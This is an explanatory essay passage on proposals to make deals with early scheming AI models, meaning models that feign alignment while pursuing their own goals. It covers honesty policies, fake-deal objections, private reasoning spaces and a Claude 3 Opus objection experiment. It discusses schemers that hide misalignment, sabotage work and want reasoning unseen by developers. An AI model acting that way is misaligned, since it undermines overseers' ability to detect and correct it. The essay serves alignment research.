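*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) proposes paying misaligned models for their help. A schemer is a model that pretends to share its developer's goals while pursuing its own. An early schemer is too weak to have much chance of taking control and has reason to expect more capable models to replace it. It might therefore accept payment for admitting its misalignment, reporting security flaws or ending its sabotage.

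Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris see the developer's credibility as the main obstacle to making a deal with a model. They suggest that the developer donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests, so that the model mainly has to trust the foundation rather than the company. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could establish whether the model had kept its side of the deal. The developer would also train the model on documents about the deal so that it would know about the deal in other conversations.

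A larger reward can make up for some doubt about whether it will be paid. In the earlier example, raising the reward from 4 to 8 would lower the required chance of payment from 75 percent to 37.5 percent. But Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris warn that an offer that is too generous may be harder to believe. They think a record of keeping promises would help, while teaching models false facts could do harm.

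Developers already tell models many false things, for example when they invent situations to test a model's behavior. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, also from 2025, Lukas Finnveden proposes three ways to make some statements trustworthy without ending such tests. Developers would not lie to models about deals or stage fake ones. They would choose a string of text, tell the truth whenever it was present, and stop ordinary users from entering it. They would also compensate models that had helped against their own interests, especially models that had been deceived.

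Finnveden applies the same rule to rewriting. Developers could use steering or training to help a model believe something true about a deal, but not to make it believe something false. He also thinks developers should avoid threatening models altogether.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for a company. The company would put its most important statements between special tags that only designated staff could use. It would log every use, and a compliance officer would publish a report each quarter. The company would save the weights of deployed models so that it could compensate the models later, and it would not remove evidence of its own violations from training data. The policy allows false statements between the tags only in pretraining data and in tests of models trained not to rely on the tags.

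Forethought concedes that developers have selected everything a model has seen, so a model could suspect that the honesty policy is part of a test. Finnveden answers that developers should make their commitments in public, because extensive real discussion would be hard to fake and might end up in the model's training data.

### Why not fake the deal?

*strategy stealing argument against ai dealmaking* raises a more basic objection. In its example, someone at an AI company proposes giving a model shares under a legal contract, and a colleague suggests showing it a fake contract instead. If the model can't tell the difference, it will behave the same way and the company will keep the shares. But a sophisticated model can anticipate this reasoning, so it won't believe a real offer either.

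The argument depends on fakes being convincing and cheap. One commenter replies that convincing fakes are hard to make, and cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 became suspicious partly because of an oddly placed "the". Another says that a developer who expects to make many deals has a reputation to protect. Suppose a real deal costs $100,000 and a convincing fake costs $20,000, with a 10 percent chance that models will find out. Honesty is then cheaper on average if discovery would cost the developer more than $800,000 in lost deals. A model therefore has some reason to trust a small offer early in a long relationship, but less reason to trust a very large one near the end.

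*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that current models have no source of information that their developers can't tamper with, but that later models may be better able to recognize a real offer. A model that did AI research inside a company would need mostly accurate knowledge of the field, including how hard it is to implant false beliefs in a model. It could then judge whether faking a deal would take more resources than honoring it. The post suggests that developers consider halting some research on implanting beliefs, so that models keep this ability.

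Reading can also prevent a deal. If a developer offers a model something in exchange for revealing its misalignment, the model may reveal it just by thinking about the offer. A developer who reads those thoughts gets the information without giving anything in return, much as the business partner gets the money by predicting the password. The same post suggests giving the model a private place to reason and a way to verify that the developer isn't reading it.

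In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib points out that a deal could be bad for the model even if the developer honors it. A model that reveals its misalignment gives the developer a reason to modify it or keep it out of use. Compensation would have to cover that loss too, and what the original model was promised may no longer fit the modified model's preferences.

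Transformer also describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, sometimes offering to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. The model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But the offer of money changed its behavior no more than a chance to raise its objections with Fish did, so the result is little evidence that the model was responding to the promise of payment. According to Finnveden, the original prompt had made false statements about Anthropic's training, so even this deal was not fully honest.

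The taxonomy of barriers also suggests replacing long-term promises, where possible, with payments that the model can check and the developer can't take back. Computing time that the model uses immediately might qualify, but money in an account doesn't if the developer could seize it later, since a model has no legal right to own property.

If the developer makes such a payment first, the model no longer has to trust it. The developer is again the trustor and the model the trustee, so one-sided reading could be enough, provided the developer can tell from its readings whether the model will do its part.
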